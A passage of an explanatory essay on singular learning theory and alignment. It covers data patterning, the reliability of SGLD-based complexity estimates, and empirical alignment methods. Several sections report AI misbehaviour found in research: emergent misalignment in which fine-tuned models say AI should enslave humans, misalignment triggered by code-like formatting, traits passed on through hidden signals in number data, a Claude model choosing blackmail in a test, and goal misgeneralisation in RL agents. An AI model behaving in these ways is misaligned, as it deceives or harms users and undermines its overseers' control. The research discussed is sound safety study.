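One remedy is to change the data in small steps and measure the response again at each one. In the two-basin model, ten steps of 0.01 in h give a forecast of 0.008 for A's share at h = 0.1, close to the true value of 0.007.

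This requires measuring the response at data distributions other than the original one, as Hitchcock and colleagues did for their grids. They trained the network on grids from a mixture of density settings between 0.35 and 0.6. For each setting, they built a separate local posterior from the loss on grids of that density, staying near the same trained weights, and estimated how that loss would respond to a small increase in density. Early in training, the response was negative below about 0.475, the middle of the range, and positive above it, so a slope measured on one side would have had the wrong sign on the other.

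When they counted only the squares that had to be filled to complete a path, the response was positive at every density and throughout training. This consistency may help explain why a single change to the data worked when they retrained.

If the observable were fixed, adding up the slopes along the path would give the total change for a shift of any size. This doesn't work with Hitchcock and colleagues' results because their observable was the loss at each density, so it changed along the path. They also measured only around one set of weights, whereas retraining on new data would lead to a different set.

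Wang and Murfet plan an "online" version of patterning that would make the corrections during training, so that each measurement describes the current network. Neither their experiments nor the reward-model experiment tested it. Lee and colleagues varied when they applied extra weight, but they fixed the windows in advance instead of adjusting the data in response to measurements.

Repeated measurement would help most where the response changes gradually, but it wouldn't reveal a basin that the local sampler can't reach. In the two-basin model, a local posterior in basin A would give a slope of zero at every step, so a developer could keep adding data with no warning that the network was about to jump to the other basin. Starting early might help, since the network may not yet have settled into either basin.

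Following the local response could also delay learning. Early in the particle network's training, the collision susceptibility was positive, meaning that more collisions in the data would raise the expected loss when the attention heads varied. A developer trying to lower that loss step by step might have removed the examples that the network later learned to handle collisions from.

Compute time is another obstacle, since repeating the reward-model measurement ten times would take about 20,000 hours on the same chips, unless a smaller model could supply the measurements. Each measurement would also have its own sampling error, which the next correction to the data would carry into training.

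## How far can the sampled estimates be trusted in large models?

Researchers calculate LLC estimates and susceptibilities from sampled network weights, so sampling errors carry over into the data weights that patterning produces. Exact sampling is impossible in a large network, so researchers use SGLD, the noisy form of gradient descent that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Each sample takes roughly as much computation as one step of ordinary training.

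### The algorithm and the estimator

SGLD starts at the trained weights w* and repeats the update

w ← w − (s/2)·nβ·∇L_m(w) + (s/2)·γ·(w* − w) + √s·ξ

where s is the step size.

- The gradient term, −(s/2)·nβ·∇L_m(w), moves the weights downhill. L_m is the loss on a random batch of m examples, and nβ sets how strongly the loss counts.
- The pull, (s/2)·γ·(w* − w), draws the weights back towards their trained values. Its strength, γ, is called the localisation strength.
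- The noise, √s·ξ, adds a random number with variance s to every weight.

The noise keeps the weights moving instead of letting them settle near a minimum. If the steps are small enough, the time the weights spend in each region approximates that region's share of the local posterior.

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from the average rise in loss over the samples:

λ̂ = nβ·(average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*))

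The factor nβ comes from the volume law. If the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum grows like ε^λ, the density of weights at a rise of exactly ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβε), which makes the average rise λ/(nβ). Multiplying that average by nβ gives λ, the LLC. With nβ = 30 and no pull, the average rise is 1/60 for the loss w² and 1/120 for the loss w⁴, so their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

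### Choosing the settings

The estimate depends on five settings, and a bad choice often shows up in the loss trace (the record of the loss at each sampling step).

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size, s | The loss is still rising when sampling ends, and the estimate is too low | The loss spikes, and the estimate is huge or the calculation fails |
| Inverse temperature, as nβ | Samples reach high losses, far from the trained solution | Batch noise grows, so sampling needs smaller steps |
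| Localisation strength, γ | The loss drifts as the weights wander into other regions | The pull determines the spread of the samples, and the estimate is too low |
| Length of each chain (sampling run) | The result changes if sampling continues | Sampling costs more, and the weights have longer to drift |
| Number of chains | Nobody can tell whether separate chains agree | Sampling costs more |

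A negative estimate is clearly wrong, because a true LLC can't be negative. It means the samples had a lower average loss than the trained weights, usually because training hadn't reached a minimum or the chain drifted to a better solution. Other errors are harder to see. Averaging over more chains reduces random error but not a bias that all the chains share.

### What the theory guarantees

A fixed step size makes the samples spread too widely. Suppose the loss has curvature a in some direction, and let k = nβa + γ be the combined effect of the loss and the pull. The correct variance of the samples in that direction is 1/k, but SGLD gives

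1 / (k·(1 − sk/4))

With nβ = 30, γ = 300 and a curvature of 100, k is 3,300. A step size of 0.0001 makes the variance 9% too large, 0.001 makes it nearly six times too large, and anything above about 0.0012 makes the chain diverge. Smaller steps reduce this bias but explore more slowly. In a flat direction, where only the pull acts, the samples need about 2/(sγ) steps to settle, which is about 67 steps at a step size of 0.0001 and 670 at 0.00001. A network has both steep and flat directions, so any single step size trades bias in the steep ones against slow exploration in the flat ones.

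Estimating the gradient from a batch adds further noise, which also matters less as the step size shrinks. The standard proofs therefore let the step size shrink towards zero while the chain runs indefinitely. In practice, researchers usually keep the step size fixed and often take only a few hundred steps.

Even those proofs may not apply to neural networks. They assume limits on how quickly the gradient grows far from the minimum, as *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains. For example, if the loss is w⁴, nβ is 30 and the step size is 0.01, the gradient term changes w by −0.6w³ at each step. Ignoring the noise and the pull toward the trained solution, a sample at w = 1 moves to 0.4, but one at w = 2 jumps to −2.8, then 10.4, then −659. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate the usual assumptions. Sampling near a trained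 solution can still work if the chain never reaches the region where it would diverge, but no existing theorem explains why it works as well as it does.

Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate could be biased at the dataset sizes and temperatures that researchers use. Watanabe proved that the estimator is unbiased only in the limit of infinitely many examples, with β proportional to 1/log n and the weights confined to a bounded region. The pull makes the weights less likely to leave such a region but doesn't confine them to it.

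### Tests on networks with known answers

The estimates have no guarantee of accuracy, but researchers can check them against theoretical LLC values for deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues' estimates for these networks were accurate even at solutions found by SGD. But the theoretical value was the lowest LLC among all of a network's optimal solutions, so it was only a lower bound on the LLC of a particular solution.

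Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark for which the exact LLC is known. They started with simple matrices whose LLC they could calculate, then changed the coordinates between layers in a way that left the LLC the same. They tested "special" solutions, the most degenerate ones, in networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights. They tested more typical "generic" solutions only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating the exact LLC for larger ones took too long.

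They compared five samplers, including plain SGLD and a version called RMSPropSGLD, which gives each weight its own step size and makes it smaller where recent gradients have been large. On special solutions in networks with about ten million weights, every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. However, many plain SGLD runs failed numerically at the step sizes that gave the best averages. RMSPropSGLD and a similar method based on the Adam optimiser were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

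RMSPropSGLD also made bad settings easier to spot. When its steps were too large, its estimates rose far above d/2, the highest LLC a network with d weights can have. Hitchcock and Hoogland then used it to track one attention head in a four-layer language model during training. Its curves were consistent across step sizes, unlike those from plain SGLD. Nobody knows the true LLC of that head, so this experiment tested stability rather than accuracy.

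The errors also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but gave values that were too low at special ones. RMSPropSGLD and the Adam-based method gave values that were consistently too high at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain why. If the type of solution changes during training, the bias could change too and be mistaken for a change in the network's complexity.

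Deep linear networks are also an incomplete test because, as Hitchcock and Hoogland warn, they don't show every form of degeneracy. Their LLC always equals half the number of independent constraints that define the nearby set of optimal solutions, but in other models it can be lower than that.

### Compressing language models

For language models, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check. They used quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of levels. A solution in a flat basin should tolerate coarser rounding. By comparing the size of a rounding cell with the volume of low-loss weights, they derived the approximate number of bits needed per weight:

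bits per weight ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

where ε is the acceptable rise in loss.

Researchers tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights at several points in training, and found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Within each model, checkpoints with higher LLC estimates generally needed more levels. The relationship was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

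That figure is less impressive than it looks, because Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits. The LLC estimates also rose during training in most of the models, and plotting the number of levels against training steps gave similar curves, so any quantity that grew steadily during training might have fitted nearly as well. A stronger test would compare models at the same stage of training whose LLCs differ for another reason, such as the learning rate.

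Other kinds of compression gave mixed support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLC estimates were mostly harder to compress, but in the largest model the relationship levelled off late in training. The pattern was roughly as expected when they added noise in proportion to each weight, but more complicated when they added the same amount of noise to every weight.

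The study also can't be used to confirm the estimated values. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. An LLC of 500 in the largest model would correspond to less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, but storing each weight with only two levels already takes one bit. The formula leaves out constants and holds only for small tolerances, so the experiment tests the predicted trend rather than the predicted number of bits.

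### Complexity at one scale

Urdshals and colleagues' estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which they list as a serious problem. Bushnaq (2024), in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, shows what such values would imply. If the loss has curvature in r of the d directions, then

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/3

Taken literally, an LLC of 500 would mean that the loss curves in at most 1,000 directions out of as many as 6.9 billion.

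A more likely explanation is that sampling misses directions in which the loss curves gently. For a simple bowl with curvature a, the true contribution to the LLC is 1/2, but even a perfect sampler would give

½ · nβa / (nβa + γ)

Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, as Baker and colleagues did for susceptibilities.

| Curvature a | Measured contribution | True contribution |
|---|---|---|
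| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

At these settings, the estimate for a network made of such bowls would be roughly half the number of directions with curvature well above 10. This supports the sceptical reading that the estimates describe local curvature at one scale rather than the quantity SLT defines.

Dmitry Vaintrob makes a broader version of this argument, objecting that real networks may never have enough data for SLT's formulas to hold. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the resulting errors could be exponentially large in something like the number of weights. For example, the loss w⁴ + w²/10,000 has a true LLC of 1/2, because the w² term dominates very close to the minimum. But sampling with nβ = 30 and no pull would give about 1/4, because the w⁴ term dominates at that scale. The estimate would approach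 1/2 only with nβ well above 50 million.

Vaintrob instead treats complexity as dependent on scale. *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning* defines a learning coefficient "at a given precision regime", and *Memorization-generalization in practice* recommends measuring it over a range of temperatures. For a simple algorithm, Vaintrob expects the coefficient to stay mostly flat, with jumps at temperatures where the noise destroys one of the network's circuits. *The generalization phase diagram* calls the experimental use of temperature one of SLT's most valuable contributions so far.

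In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob also credits SLT with correcting an older view that curvature fully controls learning. One commenter found his objection to SLT unclear and asked for more detail. According to the discussion under the post, linear networks have much lower learning coefficients than the other networks discussed, which is another reason not to rely on them alone as a test.

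The benchmark shows that the estimator can detect more than curvature. For example, the two-weight loss a²b² has no curvature at the origin but an LLC of 1/2. Hitchcock and Hoogland's special solutions include larger versions of this case, and the better samplers were accurate on them. But those samplers were run with very different settings from those used for Pythia.

| Setting | Deep linear networks | Pythia models |
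|---|---|---|
| nβ | About 72,000 | 30 |
| Localisation strength, γ | 1 | 300 |
| Number of chains | 1 | 4 |
| Steps per chain | 50,000, with the last 10% used | 100 or 200 |

Success with the first group of settings is weak evidence of accuracy with the second. Urdshals and colleagues accept that their estimates depend on the temperature, and cite a proof that temperature controls the resolution at which sampling measures the loss landscape. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, measured at the same temperature. On current evidence, an LLC estimate for a large language model is best treated as a measure of complexity at one scale, not as the LLC itself.

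### Accurate values and useful rankings

Many applications only need the estimates to rank networks correctly. Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 results, for example, depend only on comparisons between networks that differed in a single training setting. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often the estimates put two linear networks in the right order. RMSPropSGLD and the Adam-based method ranked the larger networks well over a wide range of step sizes, including small ones at which the estimated values were still inaccurate.

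Steering instead requires ranking training examples by their effect on an observable. If sampling made every susceptibility ten times too small, patterning would still find the right direction, and developers could correct the error by strengthening the intervention. But the pull shrinks some susceptibilities more than others. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another, and the observable changes at the same rate along both. Example A's loss has a slope of 1 along the first direction, and example B's has a slope of 50 along the second.

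| Localisation strength, γ (nβ = 30) | Size of response to A | Size of response to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| 300 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The observable responds twice as strongly to A as to B without the pull, but five times as strongly to B as to A with it. A ranking can therefore depend on the settings even when the sampling is perfect.

The estimates also contain random error. For the reward model, Wang and colleagues used 400 samples to estimate the effects of 74,508 preference pairs. If those samples were independent, a correlation close to zero would have a standard error of about 0.05. Successive SGLD samples tend to resemble each other, which would make the error larger. Estimates for individual pairs with weak effects are therefore unreliable, although averages over many pairs can be more informative.

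The linear-network benchmark tests LLC values and their order, and the compression study tests a trend within each model. Neither tests the covariances that susceptibilities depend on. A sampler could get the average loss right but the covariances wrong, since many different distributions of weights have the same average loss. The retraining experiments test the covariances indirectly, by showing whether the chosen data move a network in the intended direction. The reward model's gain on Hard comparisons is evidence that the ranking of its training pairs contained useful information, but it doesn't show that the susceptibilities were accurate.

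Developers could also repeat the measurement with different temperatures, pull strengths and step sizes before retraining. If the ranking changes, they can't rely on a single measurement to choose their data. If it stays the same, the settings are less of a concern, but the samples could still all be missing the same alternative solution.

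## Is theory a better guide to alignment data than trial and error?

Developers can also choose training data without measuring susceptibilities. They change the examples, train the model, test it and keep whatever works. Most current alignment methods were developed this way. In 2025 and 2026, this approach had larger effects than patterning has had so far, but it also produced results that nobody had predicted.

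### Data choices that worked without SLT

The closest comparison with patterning is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which also tried to improve reward models. The team started from the same Skywork dataset that researchers later reweighted with patterning, collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked some pairs with the help of search engines and AI models, and language models labelled others by following the human-checked examples. After each round, the team trained a reward model, found pairs it got wrong and labelled more pairs like them. A second stage filtered the remaining pairs automatically.

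The resulting reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 86.5% of RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor. It also scored 97.0% on Easy and 95.0% on Normal. Patterning gained 14.2 points on Hard but lost almost as much on Easy. However, Liu and colleagues used about 350 times as many pairs as patterning, which only reweighted existing ones.

The extra data alone would not have been enough. In an earlier version of the project, 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the initial model. In a single round of curation, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. Human judgement mattered most when the checkers had tools and detailed guidelines. Theory doesn't replace this work, because a susceptibility can't show which of two answers is correct.

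In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened much earlier in training. They suspected that language models learn how an AI assistant behaves partly from text about AI, much of which describes AI systems going wrong. To test this, they trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of written scenarios.

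| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% documents on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit extended to scenarios for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents (last column). It also persisted after further training. When both models were given the same fine-tuning and then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

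Guessing would give 50% on these questions, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that it had learned to misbehave. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain by chance, but choosing the right answer to a written question is easier than acting well as an agent. Surprisingly, after fine-tuning, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one.

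Between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave. The documents changed what the models learned from later examples, so two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification their documents discussed. The examples of good behaviour didn't determine how the model would generalise, and the documents were a practical way to reduce this underspecification.

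### Emergent misalignment and its remedies

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The rate for GPT-4.1, a newer model, was about 50%. The researchers had expected the model to learn only to write insecure code, and they call the broader effect emergent misalignment.

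Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention implied by the answers matters, as well as the code itself. But narrow data can have broad effects even without harmful intent. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), training on a narrow stance that developers might deliberately choose led to a broad ideology that they had not intended.

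According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. But once researchers knew about it, they quickly found remedies that required few resources.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) introduced the technique of adding to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving it out when the model is used. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 answered in English after training but still often used capitals. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task.

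Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. They tested this by teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned the associations.

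Stopping training early or lowering the learning rate can also reduce misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. It also reports that reducing GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues had been less hopeful about stopping early, because in their experiments the model's coding performance kept improving after the misalignment began.

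The standard tests can make such remedies look better than they are. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, as in code, the rate rose to 22.3%. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip instead.

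Two other remedies had the same weakness. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations still misbehaved when prompts resembled code. After inoculation, instructions worded like the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. The remedies still reduced misalignment overall. Dubiński and colleagues found the remedies' limits by experiment, without a theory, but they had to guess which features of the training data might act as triggers.

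Reading the data wouldn't always help with such guesses. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, training another model on the rest could make it misaligned.

### The steam engine argument

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that empirical methods may be enough for alignment, since machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no theory of how structure leads to generalisation. They reply that technologies tend to need theory once people push them far beyond normal conditions. Engineers first developed steam engines by tinkering. As they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations in Britain and France, and safety came to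 depend on thermodynamics. Nuclear reactors needed theory even more. Hoogland has used the same comparison to argue for SLT.

The comparison is good evidence that experience under ordinary conditions can be a poor guide to extreme ones. Emergent misalignment suggests that AI developers already face this problem, since a model can behave safely in a test and unsafely in use even when the only difference is the format of its answers.

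However, the theory of steam engines developed partly in response to accidents. People could investigate a burst boiler and build a better one. The conclusion that AI developers need the theory first also assumes that a failure by a very capable system could be too damaging to learn from. That may well be true, but the history of steam engines isn't evidence for it.

Engineers could also measure how extreme their conditions were, using pressure and temperature. There is no comparable measure of how far a new situation is from a model's training data. A useful theory of generalisation would have to provide one.

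Trial and error works when the tests resemble the eventual use. Doctors could use aspirin safely for decades before anyone knew how it worked because trials on patients are a reasonable guide to its effects on similar patients. The case for theory is therefore strongest for AI systems that will act in situations nobody can reproduce beforehand, and weakest for routine problems such as a reward model's preference for long answers.

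Even where theory is necessary, it needn't be SLT. Thermodynamics became useful to engineers because they could calculate with it. In the reward-model experiment, SLT gave a useful direction for changing the data, but its predictions of the effect's size were badly wrong.

### Is the necessary understanding out of reach?

The opposite objection is that nobody will understand the link between data, structure and generalisation well enough, so researchers should work on safeguards for deployed models and on policy instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable features in large language models, and that larger models might even be easier to understand if extra capacity lets them settle on simpler structures. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seems the least accessible place in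 the universe, but physics can connect it to what we observe.

These replies show that some understanding is possible, but they don't show that it will be enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be intractable. The evidence from susceptibilities is also less encouraging for larger models, since Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in larger Pythia models than in the smallest one.

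*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that researchers can automatically repeat SLT measurements for every part of a network throughout training, but can't tell from the measurements alone which computation has changed. In a language model trained on ordinary text, they also have no independently known mechanism to check the measurements against.

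But choosing data may not require a full understanding of the model. A developer might only need to know which of two datasets makes an unwanted solution less likely, much as an engineer can choose a safe pressure without tracking every molecule. Such a prediction is also easier to test, and safeguards remain useful if it is wrong.

### Has SLT predicted a surprising generalisation?

In its review of 2024, Timaeus wrote that its papers had verified key predictions of SLT. None of that work predicted an unexpected behaviour in a large language model. The best example of an advance prediction is still the one about "almost nested" strings in the bracket experiment. But the researchers in that experiment already knew both rules and had networks that followed each one. In emergent misalignment, researchers were surprised that the second solution existed.

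No published study appears to have used SLT to predict or explain emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives the closest account. It found that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and more efficient. This resembles the posterior's preference for solutions with a lower LLC, but the paper didn't measure LLCs, and it proposed the explanation after emergent misalignment had been discovered.

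Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training, rather than varying the data. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, hoping that some runs would match the others' training loss with less broad misalignment, but found no meaningful difference. Either all the runs reached the same solution, or they reached different solutions with similarly broad misalignment. LLC estimates might help distinguish these possibilities.

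SLT would also have to explain emergent misalignment better than other accounts do. Some researchers attribute it to features inside the model that represent a "misaligned persona". Others think that strengthening one feature also strengthens harmful ones that overlap with it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have supported each account with different data, models and training methods, so the existing results don't show which is better. A convincing test would use SLT to predict, before any fine-tuning, which of several new datasets will cause broad misalignment.

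Researchers could try this with susceptibilities, by sampling weights around the original model and estimating how its loss on misaligned answers would change if the training data contained more insecure code. A predicted drop in loss would be a warning that the code makes such answers more likely. However, someone would first have to think of including misaligned answers among the observables. The forecast could also miss an abrupt switch to another solution.

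Predicting the result of an experiment can also take more computation than running it. For example, fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples takes far less computation than measuring susceptibilities did for the reward model. Prediction becomes worthwhile when a training run is too expensive to repeat or too dangerous to try.

### Letting theory narrow the search

The methods differ more in cost and in how well they transfer than in the size of the models they have reached.

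| Method | Cost of one intervention | Largest model | Results on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curating preference pairs | Labelling and filtering 26 million pairs | 8 billion weights | Hard accuracy from 54.8% to 86.5% across seven models |
| Adding documents to pretraining | About 20,000 hours on H100 chips for a full run | 6.9 billion weights | Main results cover one size |
| Inoculation prompting | One added instruction and ordinary fine-tuning | GPT-4.1, size undisclosed | Also reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini and a 32-billion-weight Qwen model |
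| Patterning | About 2,000 hours on B200 chips, plus retraining | 9 billion weights, with the data weights reused at 27 billion | Worked on other Gemma models but barely on Llama |

Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could spend much less than if it added them throughout training.

None of these methods reliably predicted surprises before training. Wang and colleagues saw patterning's side effect on harmless prompts only after retraining, though the data weights then helped them trace it. Without such a record, researchers can start with a wider range of possible causes. When Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 had chosen blackmail in a test scenario, its initial hypotheses included a flaw in the behavioural training and bad generalisation from some other part of training.

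Developers who train a small model first to look for surprises could miss those that appear only in more capable models. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, so a small trial might have given false reassurance. Patterning could have the same problem if developers calculate the weights on a small model and use them on a much larger one.

In practice, patterning already combines theory with trial and error, since Wang and colleagues chose the target and strength by trying several options. Resolution proposes using theory and experiments as two separate checks against false progress, and predicts that even its formal proofs will need experimental tests.

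A simple theory can also narrow the search. If inoculation works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising, a good instruction should already produce that behaviour in the original model. Developers can check this before fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the usual instructions often failed this check, so the researchers wrote ten new versions of one and kept the best. They then tested it by fine-tuning.

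Theory could also help developers decide what to test. Zhang and colleagues found that the more an evaluation prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two tended to change. A developer could use this overlap to find the prompts that new data are most likely to affect. Within SLT, the loss kernel, which shows which inputs a network treats alike, might serve the same purpose. Either could suggest triggers that a person wouldn't think of, which the developer could then test on the trained model.

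## Could goals be recognised among the structures these methods detect?

So far, researchers have used susceptibilities to detect fairly simple structures: a circuit that continues repeated phrases, heads that match brackets, the spacing fin, and hundreds of clusters of tokens with similar roles. Wang and colleagues also reduced a reward model's style bias, but they didn't look for it inside the network. Each of these concerns how a model responds to a particular kind of input. A goal would have to explain how a model chooses between actions in many kinds of situations, including ones that weren't in training.

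### What would count as a goal?

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish goals from habits by how they combine with new knowledge. Someone who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Psychologists test for this in animals with reward devaluation, in which an outcome stops being rewarding. For example, they move the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops visiting the old place seems to have had a goal, while a rat that keeps going there has a habit.

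The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed instead that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They work out how an agent with a given goal would behave at every level of competence, find the level that best predicts the system's actual choices, and measure the improvement over random guessing. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.69 if it always goes towards the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and zero if it chooses at random.

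Together, these accounts suggest three tests:

- The goal stays the same when the means change, for example when something blocks the usual route.
- It guides choices across different situations, including new ones.
- It explains the behaviour better than a set of separate habits does.

Predicting a system's behaviour well isn't enough to identify its goal, because any fixed behaviour perfectly fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore expect to learn little from scoring a language model's goal-directedness on the text it writes. They also prove that if an agent can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one, so behaviour may not show which is the goal and which is only a means to it. They suggest that studying a network's internal algorithms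 could eventually do better, though they consider behavioural methods more practical for now.

### Going to the corner or to the cheese

The coin game is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. In another of the paper's games, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

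In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training, and the agent learned to pursue them for their own sake. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though this wasted time.

Their formal definition includes a version of the third test, in which the pursuit of some reward must explain the agent's movements better than a fixed policy that isn't aimed at anything. Even so, several goals can fit the same movements. The agent in the coin game might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, and only further experiments showed that "move right" was the better explanation.

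The training data strongly affected which goal the agent learned. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. In all these experiments, however, researchers identified the goal by changing the game and watching what the agent did.

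### Stages in learning a policy

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* applies SLT to agents like these. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return, R, is the average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Its regret is how far the return falls short of the best possible:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

Regret replaces the loss. After n episodes of play, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by exp(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ is the regret estimated from those episodes, and the free energy is approximately nGₙ + λ·log n. As in internal model selection, a simpler policy with higher regret can therefore be more probable than a better one until the agent has seen enough episodes.

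The researchers tested this on a simplified version of a game from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). A mouse moves around an open 11-by-11 grid and is rewarded for reaching the cheese. The reward shrinks with every step the mouse takes. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The researchers estimated the LLC in 25 networks trained from different random seeds.

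| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Goes to the top left corner, collecting the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose, as the theory predicts. With other settings, some networks skipped the second phase. In the run the researchers describe in most detail, stopping after 2,000 training steps would have produced an agent that preferred the corner, even though the training data rewarded going to the cheese.

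The theory is less successful at predicting when the stages occur. By a rough calculation, a mouse in phase 2 misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes, so its regret is about 0.37 higher than in phase 3. Given the LLC estimates in the table, the posterior should switch after about 4,600 episodes. But the network had not switched after 2,000 training steps, each using a whole batch of episodes. The LLC estimates may be too low, or training may lag behind the posterior. The prediction also depends on the scale of the reward, which is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten would bring the predicted switch forward without changing which policy is best.

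If the environment contains no randomness after the start of an episode, the free energy formula holds automatically for the best policies. But for a policy that is only locally the best, such as going to the corner, the formula holds only if an extra condition is met, which has to be checked.

The experiment also didn't use geometry to recognise a goal. The researchers described each phase in terms of the mouse's actions and then compared the networks' policies with those descriptions. The LLC showed that the policy had become more complex, but not what goal the mouse was pursuing. Even the third phase might not pass the tests for a goal. On an open grid, the mouse can reach the cheese from anywhere by following a few habits, such as "if the cheese is to the left, go left". The researchers didn't block the mouse's route or make the cheese worthless.

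### Why different goals might have different geometry

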